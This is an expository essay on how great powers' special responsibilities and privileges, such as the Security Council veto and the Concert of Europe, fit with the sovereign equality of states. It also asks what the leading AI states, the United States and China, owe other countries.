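# Special Responsibilities of Great Powers and the Sovereign Equality of States

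## Great powers, equal states and the question AI raises

A great power is roughly one of the strongest states of its day. Governments and scholars often say that great powers have special responsibilities, meaning duties to keep international order that other states do not share, and special rights to match. Sovereign equality is the principle that all states have equal legal standing, whatever their size or strength. The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, contains both ideas.

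Article 2 of the UN Charter lists sovereign equality as its first principle, and every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. The Security Council, by contrast, has fifteen members, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Under Article 23, China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's seat), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately.

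Under Article 27, a non-procedural decision needs nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This gives each permanent member a veto, though the Charter doesn't use that word. If fourteen members vote for a resolution and France votes against it, the resolution fails. Elected members can also block a resolution, but only if seven of them withhold their votes. Any party to a dispute, including a permanent member, must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle that dispute peacefully. This rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or armed force, so a permanent member can veto those measures against itself.

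Bisley (2012), in *Great Powers in the Changing International Order*, finds two conflicting beliefs behind these articles. One is that all sovereign states are equal, regardless of stature. The other is that international order can emerge only if a few dominant states underpin it and receive special privileges in return. The best-known attempt to explain how states could hold both beliefs comes from the English School.

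### A society without a government

The English School is a tradition in the study of international relations. In *The English school of international relations*, Jones (1981) treated it as a distinct school to argue that it should be closed because its writers had begun to repeat themselves, but the name stayed in use. Jones counted Charles Manning and Martin Wight as its seminal thinkers and Hedley Bull among its active core.

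Its main claim is that states form a society even though they have no government above them. Scholars of international relations call that condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler and not necessarily disorder. Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form an international society when they are aware of some common interests and values, accept common rules as binding on themselves, and help run common institutions.

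Bull used "institution" to mean a settled practice rather than an organisation. He identified five: war, diplomacy, international law, the balance of power and great power management. War is on the list because states accept rules about who may wage it and for what cause. Diplomacy is a simpler example of how a rule can hold with nobody to enforce it. A government could easily seize a foreign embassy in its capital, but it almost never does, because it has its own diplomats abroad and wants the practice to survive.

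Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, see a system of rivals where the English School sees a society. Regime theorists also study cooperation, but *The primary institutions of international society*, which compares regime theory with the English School, notes that they mostly look at self-interested actors who negotiate rules on one issue, such as fishing or arms control. The English School gives more weight to shared values and usually looks at international society as a whole. It also resists picturing the world as one large state, a habit its members call the domestic analogy. Alexander Astrov, in an essay for E-IR, counts that resistance among the school's major tenets. Followed consistently, it means that order among states does not require a world government.

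Bisley sets out the argument that great powers solve a practical problem with sovereign equality, but rejects it as outdated. If all states are sovereign and equal, none has authority over the rest, and no central body can enforce the rules. But power is uneven, and only states with large resources can make others comply. A society of states that wants its rules to hold therefore has reason to enlist these powerful states, offering them special rights in return for special duties. On this view, the privileges of a few help preserve a society of equals, even though they contradict its first principle. Bisley argues that the conditions under which great powers could manage international order disappeared more than a century ago.

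### What makes a power great

English School writers generally start from the three-part definition of great powers in Bull (1977), *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*. First, there must be two or more powers of comparable status, forming something like a club with a rule of membership. Second, its members must stand in the front rank of military strength. Third, other states must recognise them as having certain special rights and duties, and their own leaders and peoples must also believe they have them.

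Great powers must belong to a club of peers, so the term would not fit a single state that was far stronger than all the others. The more familiar requirement, military rank, excludes states that are rich or admired but could not hold their own in a major war.

Bull differs from most other writers on the subject by making recognition part of the definition of a great power. The nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke thought a great power had to be able to maintain itself against all others, even if they united. Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, ranked states by population and territory, resources, economic capacity, military strength, political stability and competence. Wight's test was whether a state's interests were as wide as the system of states. An observer with good enough information could apply any of these tests without asking what other governments thought.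 Bull's definition depends on the attitudes of other states, which can withhold recognition from a state whose army they fear.

Bull held that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were not, properly speaking, great powers. They had armies of the first rank, but neither they nor others regarded them as having special rights and duties. Many historians would find this strange, but it makes sense if "great power" names a position in a society, as "judge" does, and not only an amount of force.

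A state can also gain the standing of a great power without the usual strength. *What does it take to be a great power?* (2014) examines how France joined the five leading powers at the end of the Second World War although it lacked the usual capabilities. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin remarked that France had only eight divisions in the war, while Yugoslavia had twelve and the Poles thirteen. The article explains France's success by its earlier rank, its part in the victory and the benefits other governments saw in including it. A count of divisions would not have predicted who received a permanent seat, but the case does not prove that strength is irrelevant. France obtained the privileges first, and the article treats recognition as a great power as a possible long-run result of them.

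Scholars disagree about whose recognition matters. Bisley argues that it is the recognition of international society at large. Weaker states consent, sometimes grudgingly, because they too depend on the order that the great powers maintain. According to Astrov, the English School scholar Ian Clark finds that the consent behind a great-power directorate is limited to the great powers themselves. If Clark is right, a small group of states could give one another great-power status, and objections from other states would not undo it. The international lawyer Gerry Simpson uses the term "legalised hegemony" for an order in which the law grants a few powerful states special rights and duties, and weaker states acknowledge them.

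A realist would answer that recognition follows strength and adds little to it. *Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, argues instead that the United States' power over a global problem depends on whether others accept its role, and so varies from one issue to another. Stephen Walt (2013), reviewing the book, objected that its own cases show that material capability still matters most in deciding whether a state can even contemplate a special role. Bull's definition is consistent with much of this objection, since it already requires military strength. The remaining dispute is over what others' acceptance adds to that strength.

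### Responsibility as accountability

The word "responsibility" has at least two meanings. A storm is responsible for a flood if it caused the flood, whereas a minister responsible for flood defences has a duty and must answer to someone for how well they carry it out. *From Moral to Political Responsibility in a Globalized Age* separates causal responsibility from accountability in this way, and adds moral agency, the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, which a storm lacks. Anyone who speaks of a state's duties assumes that the state, acting through its government, has enough of this capacity to hold them.

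Causing a harm and having to answer for it often go together, but not always. An epidemic may begin in a country whose government broke no rule and neglected no precaution. The members of the Security Council, meanwhile, must deal with wars they did nothing to start, because the members of the United Nations "confer on the Security Council primary responsibility" for international peace and security under Article 24 of the Charter.

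Causation can still be a good reason for assigning a duty. Under what political theorists call the contribution principle, whoever contributed to a harm should bear the burden of dealing with it. *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* notes that people have already applied other ethical principles to climate change. Ability to help is an obvious alternative, since the state that caused a problem may be unable to solve it.

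*The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* defines accountability by two conditions: those who are owed an account must have information about what the powerful have done, and they must be able to impose some sanction. The Security Council meets these conditions unevenly. It must report to the General Assembly every year, which provides at least some information. The Assembly can sanction elected members, who leave after two years and need its votes to return, but permanent members never stand for election. The Assembly can also expel a state from the UN for persistently violating the Charter's principles, but only on the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member could veto.

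Penalties can also be informal. Hansen-Magnusson and Vetterlein (2020) argue that research on responsibility has to address formal and informal accountability together. A government that ignores its duties may lose votes, partners or credibility even where no court can penalize it. It is harder to say how much such losses restrain a very strong state, and the effect probably varies by state and issue.

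### General and special responsibilities

Some duties belong to every member of international society. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, for example, requires all members to refrain from the threat or use of force against the territory or independence of any state. This general responsibility fits easily with sovereign equality because it binds Luxembourg as much as the United States.

Only some members of a group have a special responsibility, and the others may hold them to account for it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, states with such weapons have different obligations from states without them. The nuclear-weapon states, for instance, promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone. Even here, it can be hard to tell whether a duty affects what states do. Walt observes that the United States and Russia may have cut their arsenals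 because they accepted a special responsibility under the treaty, or simply because the cuts saved money and steadied relations between them.

A special responsibility need not belong to a great power. In *A practice in search of a theory* (2012), the opening chapter of their book, Bukovansky and colleagues describe how understanding of the idea has changed. At first, special responsibilities came with membership of a fixed group, the great powers. Later thinking was more flexible about who counts as special, and for what purpose, so a state might have a special responsibility in finance but none in nuclear affairs.

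States may also talk of responsibility when they want something else. Walt notes that governments claim special responsibilities to rally support at home for costly action abroad, and at other times to exempt themselves from rules that weaker states must follow. Although the English School gives great powers an important role, Wight distrusted their talk of restraint and suspected that they wished to "monopolize the right to create international conflict". A right or exemption that a state takes in the name of responsibility, without acceptance by other states or accountability to them, is a claimed privilege.

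Five questions help distinguish a special responsibility from a claimed privilege: what the duty is, who granted it, what rights come with it, to whom the holder answers, and how it can change. These questions can be harder to apply than they look. Under Articles 23 to 27 of the Charter, for example, the whole Security Council has the duty to maintain peace, but only its five permanent members have a veto.

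### The leading AI states

Advanced artificial intelligence raises the same questions in a field that the drafters of the Charter could not have had in mind. Companies and laboratories in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems. Some of the feared dangers, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the systems, could reach countries that had no part in building them and no say in how others did. Both states have permanent seats on the Security Council and are among the strongest military powers, but neither fact settles what they owe others when it comes to AI. One could argue that they owe the rest of the world protection, because the danger arises in laboratories under their laws and their governments are best placed to inspect or stop the work. One could also conclude from the same facts that these two governments should decide what everyone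 else may build. The question is whether the leading AI states have duties to other states, the right to direct them, or both.

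## What sovereign equality guarantees and what it permits

Under the principle of sovereign equality, most rules bind a state only if it has accepted them. This is an obstacle for any state that wants to direct others, in AI or in any other field. But the principle also lets states agree to arrangements that give some of them far more say than others.

### From the dwarf and the giant to Article 2(1)

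The classic statement of sovereign equality is in *The Law of Nations* (1758), by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. He argued that people are naturally equal, and that nations are too, because they consist of people and live together with no ruler above them. Strength makes no difference: "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", and a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom. Lee (2023), in *Vattel & Bodin*, traces the comparison to the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who wrote that an elephant is no more an animal than an ant is, and that tiny Ragusa was no less a state than the empires of the Turks or the Spaniards.

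Vattel concluded that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for any other, and that each nation judges for itself what its duties require. He thought nations owed one another help, but he held that where a duty depends on a nation's own judgment, other nations may ask it to act but may not compel it. He allowed one large exception, which is that nations may use force to stop another that openly tramples on the laws that keep them all safe. He gave this right equally to all nations, strong or weak.

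Vattel applied sovereign equality mainly to European states. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, point out that he accepted agreements with China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as binding, yet called the Ottomans a savage nation that others might punish. Even within Europe, the idea had little influence on diplomats. In 1793 the abbé Henri Grégoire, a politician of the French Revolution, proposed a declaration of the rights of nations that would have abolished all ranks among their representatives, but the National Convention never adopted it. The German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens thought such principles self-evident but useless in practice, since the envoy of San Marino would never be the equal of the ambassador of France.

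The League of Nations did not rest on sovereign equality either. In 1919 Japan asked for a clause in its founding treaty promising the nationals of all member states equal treatment regardless of race. Australia and the United States, which restricted the rights of Japanese immigrants, rejected it. Japan then asked only for a line in the preamble endorsing the equality of nations. That also failed, because the decision required unanimity.

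The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China introduced the phrase "sovereign equality" into the plans for what became the United Nations in a 1943 declaration. Two years later, Article 2(1) of the UN Charter based the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". The same four governments also received permanent seats on the Security Council.

### The elements of the principle

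The Charter does not define sovereign equality, although a subcommittee at the San Francisco conference of 1945 drafted a short definition. In 1970 the General Assembly reused most of that draft in the Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations, whose preamble makes sovereign equality a condition for achieving the UN's purposes. Under the Declaration, all states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences, and sovereign equality includes six elements:

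- States are juridically equal, meaning equal in law.
- Each state has the rights that come with full sovereignty.
- Each state must respect the personality of other states, meaning their separate legal existence.
- Every state's territorial integrity and political independence are inviolable.
- Each state may freely choose and develop its political, social, economic and cultural systems.
- Each state must carry out its international obligations in good faith and live in peace with others.

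Only the freedom to choose a system was new in substance. As Koskenniemi and Kari explain, it came from drafts by socialist and developing countries and suited a world split between communist and capitalist governments.

The newly independent countries hoped to use the Declaration to fight economic inequality, while Western governments preferred to restate the Charter. The proposals that failed to win consensus included a right of states to dispose freely of their natural resources, a right to remove foreign military bases, a ban on experiments that harm other countries, and equal participation in international institutions and multilateral treaties. The Declaration therefore makes all states equal members of the international community but does not promise them an equal part in running its institutions.

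Courts have also resisted treating economic equality as a legal requirement. When Tunisia and Libya asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to help divide the seabed between them, Tunisia pointed out that it was the poorer country. The Court answered in 1982 that wealth was too changeable to consider, since a poor country might become rich by discovering a valuable resource.

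### Three kinds of equality

"Equal in law" can still mean several things. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013), Simpson separates formal, legislative and existential equality.

Formal equality is equality before the law, above all in court. It lets each state enforce whatever rights it has, but does not require all states to have the same rights. A landlocked state, for instance, has no territorial sea, but this does not violate its formal equality. Under the statute of the International Court of Justice, the Security Council may set conditions for certain states that are not parties to the statute to use the Court, but it may not put the parties to a case in unequal positions.

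Legislative equality concerns how states make law. In Simpson's weak version, rules bind a state only if it has consented to them. In his strong version, states also have an equal part in making treaties, setting up international organisations and forming customary law, the unwritten law that develops from practices states follow and accept as obligatory.

Existential equality is a state's right to exist, free from forcible intervention, and to organise itself as it likes within the limits of human rights and international criminal law. The International Court of Justice upheld this freedom in 1986, when it ruled on a case that Nicaragua's left-wing government had brought against the United States for supporting the contras, an armed rebel movement. The judgment, quoted in *A Political Theory of State Equality* (Green, 2023), held that a state does not violate customary international law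 by adhering to a particular political doctrine.

Great-power privileges, above all the veto, most plainly breach the strong version of legislative equality. The weak version survives in a somewhat looser form, because every UN member, by accepting the Charter, agreed in advance to decisions it might later oppose.

Formal equality holds almost completely until a judgment has to be enforced. Nicaragua, with fewer than four million people, won most of its case against the United States. But if the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner's recourse under the Charter is to the Security Council. Nicaragua went there in October 1986, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the ruling.

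The effect on existential equality is harder to determine. The Council may authorise force against a state that threatens the peace, but in practice the veto exempts the five states that hold it. After 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a broader right to put down constitutional revolutions in other countries, which denied those countries the choice of their own government. Legalised hegemony, Simpson's term for great-power privilege with a basis in law, can therefore damage existential equality as well as voting rights, depending on which privileges the law grants.

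### Rules that need consent

Vattel thought it evident that a treaty binds only its parties. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codified much of treaty law, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. If two countries agree to stop fishing in a stretch of the high seas, boats from a third country may still fish there. An agreement on AI between the United States and China would likewise bind only those two countries.

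The International Court applied the same thinking to weapons in the Nicaragua case. The United States had argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intentions. The judges declined to assess this claim, finding that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this holds for all states without exception. A neighbour with good reason to fear a state's arsenal may complain, arm itself, or offer a treaty, but its fear does not legally oblige the state to limit its weapons.

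The ruling concerned the possession of arms and did not free Nicaragua to use them against its neighbours. It also left room for outside decisions to limit some arsenals, because the word "otherwise" in the ruling can cover a lot. In 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had no treaty with the Council about missiles, but it had joined the UN in 1945 and promised to carry out the Council's decisions. A state that consents to join an institution can thus be bound, decades later, by an obligation that its government at the time would never have chosen.

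Customary law is also hard to reconcile with the idea that states are bound only by their own will. A state that says nothing while a custom forms may be bound by it, and lawyers generally hold that a new state is bound by the customs already in force. The Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans saw this difficulty in a 1964 book on state equality, which Simpson discusses. Newly independent states wanted a strong form of equality and could have used it to reject rules that predated them.

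Treaties can also affect states that never signed them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could bring a claim against a state outside the organisation. The Court reasoned that the UN's founders, who made up the great majority of states, could create a body whose legal existence even non-members had to accept. This reasoning falls well short of allowing a majority of states, let alone two powerful ones, to impose duties on all the others.

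### Inequality by agreement

States that are free to refuse unequal rules are also free to accept them, as they did in the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments. Koskenniemi and Kari note that the Fund's 1944 founding agreement, unlike the UN Charter, did not mention sovereign equality and made votes depend on contributions.

Each member of the International Monetary Fund receives the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, which is its subscription measured in the Fund's unit of account. Basic votes make up only about 5.5 per cent of the total, so nearly all votes depend on quotas. The United States holds around 16.5 per cent of the votes. Since the most important decisions, including changes to quotas, need 85 per cent, it can block them alone. This is effectively a veto, but it depends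 on the country's share of the votes, whereas the Security Council veto belongs to a fixed list of countries. Another country could gain the same power if its quota grew large enough, but the United States would have to agree to the new quota.

Legally, none of this violates sovereign equality. Each member accepted the voting rules when it joined, and any member may leave, as Poland did in 1950 before rejoining in 1986. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement among European states, the United States and Canada, listed the right to belong or not to belong to international organisations among the rights of sovereign equals.

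Consent helps to establish who granted a privilege, but it is weak evidence that they granted it freely. Many states that became independent after 1945 had no part in writing the post-war economic rules, and a government running out of foreign currency can hardly choose to stay outside the International Monetary Fund. The law still gives its signature the same weight as any other. Some agreed inequalities do favour weaker states, however. World trade rules, for example, allow preferential treatment for developing countries.

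### Seats on a court, 1907

States have sometimes refused to sign away their equality. In 1907, the second Hague Peace Conference brought together 44 states to discuss the laws of war and the peaceful settlement of disputes. According to Chandler's *International Justice*, it was the first gathering of modern states at which non-European representatives outnumbered European ones.

The United States, Germany and Britain proposed a standing court of seventeen judges to work alongside the existing system, in which states picked arbitrators from a list for each dispute. A bench of that size could not include a judge from each of the 44 states. Eight powers would always have one: Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. The other states would take turns, for periods that varied with their supposed importance.

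Ruy Barbosa, the head of the Brazilian delegation, objected that this would write a ranking of states into law. He did not deny that some countries were stronger than others, but argued that a court exists to decide cases without regard to strength, so it was the last place where strength should determine who sat. He proposed that every state appoint a judge and that the judges sit in rotation on equal terms. Supporters of the original plan replied that large powers would not submit serious disputes to a court on which they might have no judge, and that a court without their cases would be of little use.

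Neither side gave way. The conference recommended a draft convention for the court but left out the method of choosing its judges, and the court was never created. The conference did adopt a convention for a separate court to hear appeals over ships captured in war, with guaranteed places for the same eight powers, but that convention never entered into force.

The solution came in 1920 with the Permanent Court of International Justice. Its judges needed a majority in both the League's Assembly, where all members sat, and its Council, where the great powers had permanent seats. No state had a right to a judge, and neither large nor small states could fill the bench without the other group. The General Assembly and the Security Council now elect the judges of the International Court of Justice the same way, voting separately and without a veto. For decades, candidates from the Security Council's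 permanent members nearly always won by custom, but they had no legal right to a seat. In 2017 Britain withdrew its candidate after most of the General Assembly had backed India's.

Since Barbosa's stand, Brazil has sought a higher rank for itself. It left the League in 1926 after failing to obtain a permanent seat on its Council, and it now seeks one on the Security Council. A government may object to a hierarchy on principle or because of its own place in it, and outsiders find the two motives difficult to tell apart.

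### Is equality a fiction?

The Scottish jurist James Lorimer thought the doctrine of sovereign equality false. In 1883 he wrote that lawyers had endlessly repeated that states were equal and absolutely independent, but concluded that both ideas might be "safely repudiated by history". States differ enormously in size, wealth and power, and he saw no reason for the law to disregard this. The only equality he could accept was that of parties before a court.

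Lorimer was right that states are unequal in power, and Vattel had already conceded this when he compared them to a dwarf and a giant. They disagree about how the law should treat that inequality. Lorimer's answer shows the danger of basing legal status on differences between peoples. He sorted humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage groups and gave full legal recognition only to the first. European lawyers of his day used similar rankings to defend colonial rule.

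The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued in 1944 that legal equality means states have the same capacity for rights and duties, not the same rights and duties. He thought it added almost nothing to say that states in the same conditions have the same rights, because a rule that gave privileges to any state that was a great power would satisfy this formula. Equality in this sense is therefore not enough to rule out the veto or any other privilege of rank. Judging such a privilege also requires asking whether the condition for it is a good one and whether the other states accepted it.

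Kelsen still thought sovereign equality could be useful for building institutions. Koskenniemi and Kari recount his argument that an effective peace organisation of sovereign equals needed a court with compulsory jurisdiction at its centre, so that an impartial body would decide who had broken the law. The UN's founders chose a political council instead and made the Court's jurisdiction depend on states' consent.

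A more recent dispute is over whether states deserve equality or merely benefit from it. On the instrumental view, equality is a legal fiction worth keeping because it promotes peace. Green finds this view incomplete. He argues that states merit equal standing because each is a political community, a space in which people can carry on politics, even where its government is undemocratic or unjust. He also shows the problem with basing equality on performance. Germany and Turkey had populations of similar size in 2019, but the European Court of Human Rights had 182 pending cases against Germany and 9,236 against Turkey. If standing depended on respect for rights, the two could not be equals, and someone would have to judge each state's record.

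For Koskenniemi and Kari, the main practical merit of formal equality is that nobody has to grade states. In a society of states with little trust or solidarity, a rule that treats every state alike gives officials and judges no discretion to abuse. But the rule is crude, because it treats states alike even when their circumstances call for different treatment, and it excludes communities such as Tibet and Western Sahara that may resemble states in the ways that matter.

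Others doubt that some states have earned this protection. The political scientist Robert Jackson called many post-colonial countries, particularly in Africa, "quasi-states" because they owed their independence largely to international courtesy and had yet to show much capacity to govern. He argued that the rules of sovereignty had come to favour the weak for the first time in modern history, which defenders of sovereign equality might consider a merit.

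Kingsbury's defence of sovereignty in *Sovereignty and Inequality* (1998) is the most useful because he concedes that the idea is flawed and that it has helped international lawyers neglect inequality by treating poverty as each state's own business. He still prefers it to the available alternatives, arguing that without it restraints on coercive intervention would weaken, people would have less room for their own politics, and the world might again divide into zones with different rules. Very small states have gained modest benefits from it. They have the same procedural standing as the largest states at the International Court, and groups of them have had some influence in climate negotiations.

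Sovereign equality does not always stop a strong state that is determined to act. Nicaragua won its case, but the United States did not comply with the judgment. The judgment still established that the United States had broken the law, and under the kind of legal order Lorimer wanted, Nicaragua might have had no case to bring. Kingsbury also observes that most legal writers treat the Security Council and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as anomalies, however necessary, in a system of equals. A state seeking a new privilege therefore has to justify it, which it would not have to do if rank were the rule.

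## What great powers are supposed to do for international order

Great powers usually justify their privileges by the work they do for everyone else. Bull gave the fullest account of that work in 1977.

In a 1971 essay, reprinted in Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008), Bull defined international order as a pattern of relations that sustains the elementary goals of coexistence among states. States need some limit on violence, some confidence that others will keep their promises, and some security in what they hold. Order in this sense is not the same as peace or justice, since a war may serve it by stopping a state that threatens all the others, and an unfair settlement may do so by ending a quarrel.

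Bull thought inequality made order easier. He found it hard to see how states could ever settle their conflicts if they were all equally strong. In *The Anarchical Society* he listed six functions of great powers. Great powers manage their relations with one another by preserving the general balance of power, avoiding or controlling crises, and limiting wars. They also use their strength over weaker states through local preponderance, spheres of influence, and concert or condominium. Bull said great powers can, and sometimes do, perform these functions, but often cause disorder instead.

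### How great powers manage one another

A general balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dominate the whole system. Great powers preserve it by arming, forming alliances and opposing any state that comes close to dominance. Bull valued the balance mainly because it prevents one state from absorbing the others into a single empire. He also thought international law depended on it. States follow the law largely because they want others to do the same, and a state that nobody could resist would not have that reason.

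Great powers have sometimes sacrificed weak states to maintain the balance. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain more than the others, and by 1795 they had divided up the whole country. Bull conceded that the balance must look like "a brutal principle" to a state sacrificed to it, but he still put the survival of the system first. *Beyond the Pejorative* (Hast, 2012), a study of spheres of influence, contrasts Bull's view with the work of the historian Herbert Butterfield, who found that eighteenth-century writers credited the balance with preserving small states and giving them room for a foreign policy of their own. Both views have some truth in them, because a small state gains from having several strong neighbours that distrust one another but is in danger when they agree.

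Crisis control has a more obvious benefit. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba and sent its navy to stop further deliveries. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, and President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The next year the two governments set up a direct line between their capitals. Every country gained from the settlement, since a nuclear war would have harmed states that had no part in the dispute. But Cuba had no say in it, and Fidel Castro learned of it from the news. The two powers had also created the danger themselves, and Bull accepted that great powers sometimes manufacture crises.

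Great powers can limit war by avoiding war with each other and by restraining the wars of smaller states. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the Soviet Union and the United States flew in weapons for opposite sides, which helped to prolong the war. Two weeks after the attack, they helped to stop it by jointly sponsoring the Security Council resolution that called for a ceasefire.

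Miller and Kagan (2020), in *The Great Powers and Regional Conflicts*, argue that great powers can neither cause nor end regional conflicts but can intensify or mitigate them. They studied Eastern Europe and the Balkans from the end of the Napoleonic wars to the years after the Cold War. If they are right, knowing that great powers are present in a region doesn't help much in predicting whether it will be peaceful, because much depends on how they are involved. Local people suffer most of the harm when two great powers tolerate a war so long as it doesn't spread.

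### How great powers use their strength over others

Bull distinguished types of local preponderance by how much force the strong state uses. Under "dominance", it uses force habitually and disregards its neighbours' rights, as the United States did in Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century. Under "primacy", it leads without force because the others accept its lead, as the United States did in its alliance with Western Europe. Under "hegemony", which falls between the two, it uses force only occasionally and reluctantly, as Bull thought the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe.

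A great power's dominance of a region can suppress local disputes. Hungary and Romania had long disputed Transylvania, but they could hardly fight over it while both belonged to the Soviet bloc. The Hungarians suffered under this order in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed their uprising, as did the Czechs and Slovaks in 1968, when Soviet-led forces ended their government's reforms. Moscow justified the 1968 invasion with what became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, which held that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries. The United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 to prevent a government it feared would turn communist. Bull saw "systematic injustice" to smaller nations in both regions.

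Adam Watson, a British diplomat who worked with Bull, doubted that any society of states could do without some hegemony. In his recollections in *Remembering Hedley*, he maintains that every known international system had a degree of it and that a wholly anarchical society of states has never existed. Bull tended at first to see hegemony as a defect that the world might outgrow. According to Watson, he became more interested in the role it actually played as he read more history.

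Great powers establish spheres of influence when they reach an understanding to respect each other's local preponderance. In October 1944 Winston Churchill handed Joseph Stalin a note proposing shares of influence in the Balkans, with 90 per cent for the Soviet Union in Romania and 90 per cent for Britain in Greece. Stalin ticked the note, and he did not intervene two months later when British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens. The understanding helped to prevent a clash between allies, but the Greeks and Romanians had no part in it.

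Hast relies heavily on Paul Keal, whose 1983 book she believes was the only earlier study of the subject. Keal argued that states came to rely on tacit understandings about spheres of influence because, once they had accepted sovereignty as a universal principle, they could no longer agree on them openly as the colonial powers had. The United States, for example, condemned the Soviet invasions of 1956 and 1968 but sent no troops. Keal thought that such restraint contributed to order because it took whole regions out of the contest between the superpowers. But this arrangement works only while relations stay fixed, and relations change. A dependent country may rebel, and its revolt may draw in another great power. Keal called spheres of influence "necessarily unjust", even when they help to keep order.

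Bull was more willing to see some good in them. He distinguished negative agreements, in which powers promise to keep out of each other's areas, from positive ones, in which they divide a common task. His example of a positive agreement was the 1945 occupation of Germany by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which all wanted to prevent a Nazi revival. He borrowed the idea of a "sphere of responsibility" from the American journalist Walter Lippmann. The German case shows how easily such a sphere can change its character, since by 1949 the occupation zones had become two rival states.

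Great powers can also act jointly, in a concert or a condominium. In a concert, they consult and cooperate on agreed goals. In a condominium, they jointly rule over matters that concern other states. The United States and China would resemble a concert if they consulted about AI dangers that both wished to avoid, but they would be a condominium if they decided together what all other countries could build. The most famous example of joint action, the Concert of Europe, had elements of both.

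### The Concert of Europe

Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia defeated Napoleon and redrew Europe's borders at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815. In November 1815 they promised to meet periodically to discuss their common interests and keep the peace. They admitted France, their former enemy, to the group in 1818.

The Concert had no charter, secretariat or voting rules. The five powers met at congresses of ministers, and later more often at conferences of ambassadors in one of the capitals. They worked by agreement, and a power that disagreed could stay away or refuse to take part. The main rule, which nobody wrote down in full, was that no great power should change the territorial settlement without consulting the others. According to *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power*, the period differed from others in how the powers dealt with one another and in what they wanted. Wight thought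 that their standards of good faith and restraint were perhaps higher than at any other time. Bull stressed that they had agreed to treat the general balance as a common objective, rather than leave it to emerge by accident from their rivalry.

Their treatment of other states was more calculating. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, advised treating the smaller states at Vienna with respect and seeking their approval for what the great powers had already decided. In an essay for E-International Relations, Astrov quotes him as saying that in this way you "keep the power by concert and management in your own hands", and traces the word "management" in Bull's theory to this kind of language. The congress never met as a full assembly to debate the settlement. Spain, once the strongest state in Europe, was so dissatisfied that it did not accept the final treaty until 1817. The Ottoman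 Empire, which ruled much of the Balkans, stayed outside the Concert until 1856, and even then recognition did not guarantee its territory.

The Concert worked best over Belgium. In 1830 the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king, who had been given their country in the Vienna settlement. France sympathised with the rebels, while Prussia and Russia sided with the king, so the revolt could have started a general war. The ambassadors of the five powers met in London and agreed that Belgium should be independent and permanently neutral. When the Dutch resisted, a French army and a British blockade forced them to give way. The final treaty of 1839 also made the Belgians return parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that they had held since the revolt. The five powers had avoided a general war, but they had imposed terms on both the Dutch and the Belgians.

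The great powers could not agree on how far their authority reached. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to suppress constitutional revolutions and approved an Austrian invasion of Naples in 1821. Castlereagh had already objected that the alliance was never a union for governing the world or for supervising the internal affairs of other states. Britain stopped attending regular congresses after 1822, and the powers met only when a particular problem required it.

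No two of the five fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea. The Concert probably deserves some credit for those four decades of peace, but exhaustion after the Napoleonic wars and a shared fear of revolution also helped. France, Austria and Prussia then fought the wars that led to the unification of Italy and Germany, and no congress prevented them. The Concert still revived occasionally, revising the Balkan settlement at Berlin in 1878 and holding a conference of ambassadors in London in 1912 and 1913 to contain the Balkan wars. But by then the powers had formed two opposing alliances and no longer shared the aim of preserving a general balance. In July 1914 Britain proposed another conference of ambassadors, but Germany refused and the Concert could not make it attend.

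Zala (2016) argues in *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth-century international society* that great power management can work even when it is unclear which states are great powers. Perceptions of who counted as a great power were more fluid in the nineteenth-century "golden age" of great power management than standard accounts suggest, and contemporaries could disagree about whether power lay with several states, two, or even one. Italy, for instance, joined the great powers after its unification, although it was weaker than the others. Zala concludes that predictions of the end of great power management in today's uncertain order may be mistaken. This is a useful but partial answer to Bisley's view that the role is outdated, because management can also fail when membership is fairly clear, as it did in 1914, when the Concert failed because its members wanted different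 things.

### Keeping the role acceptable

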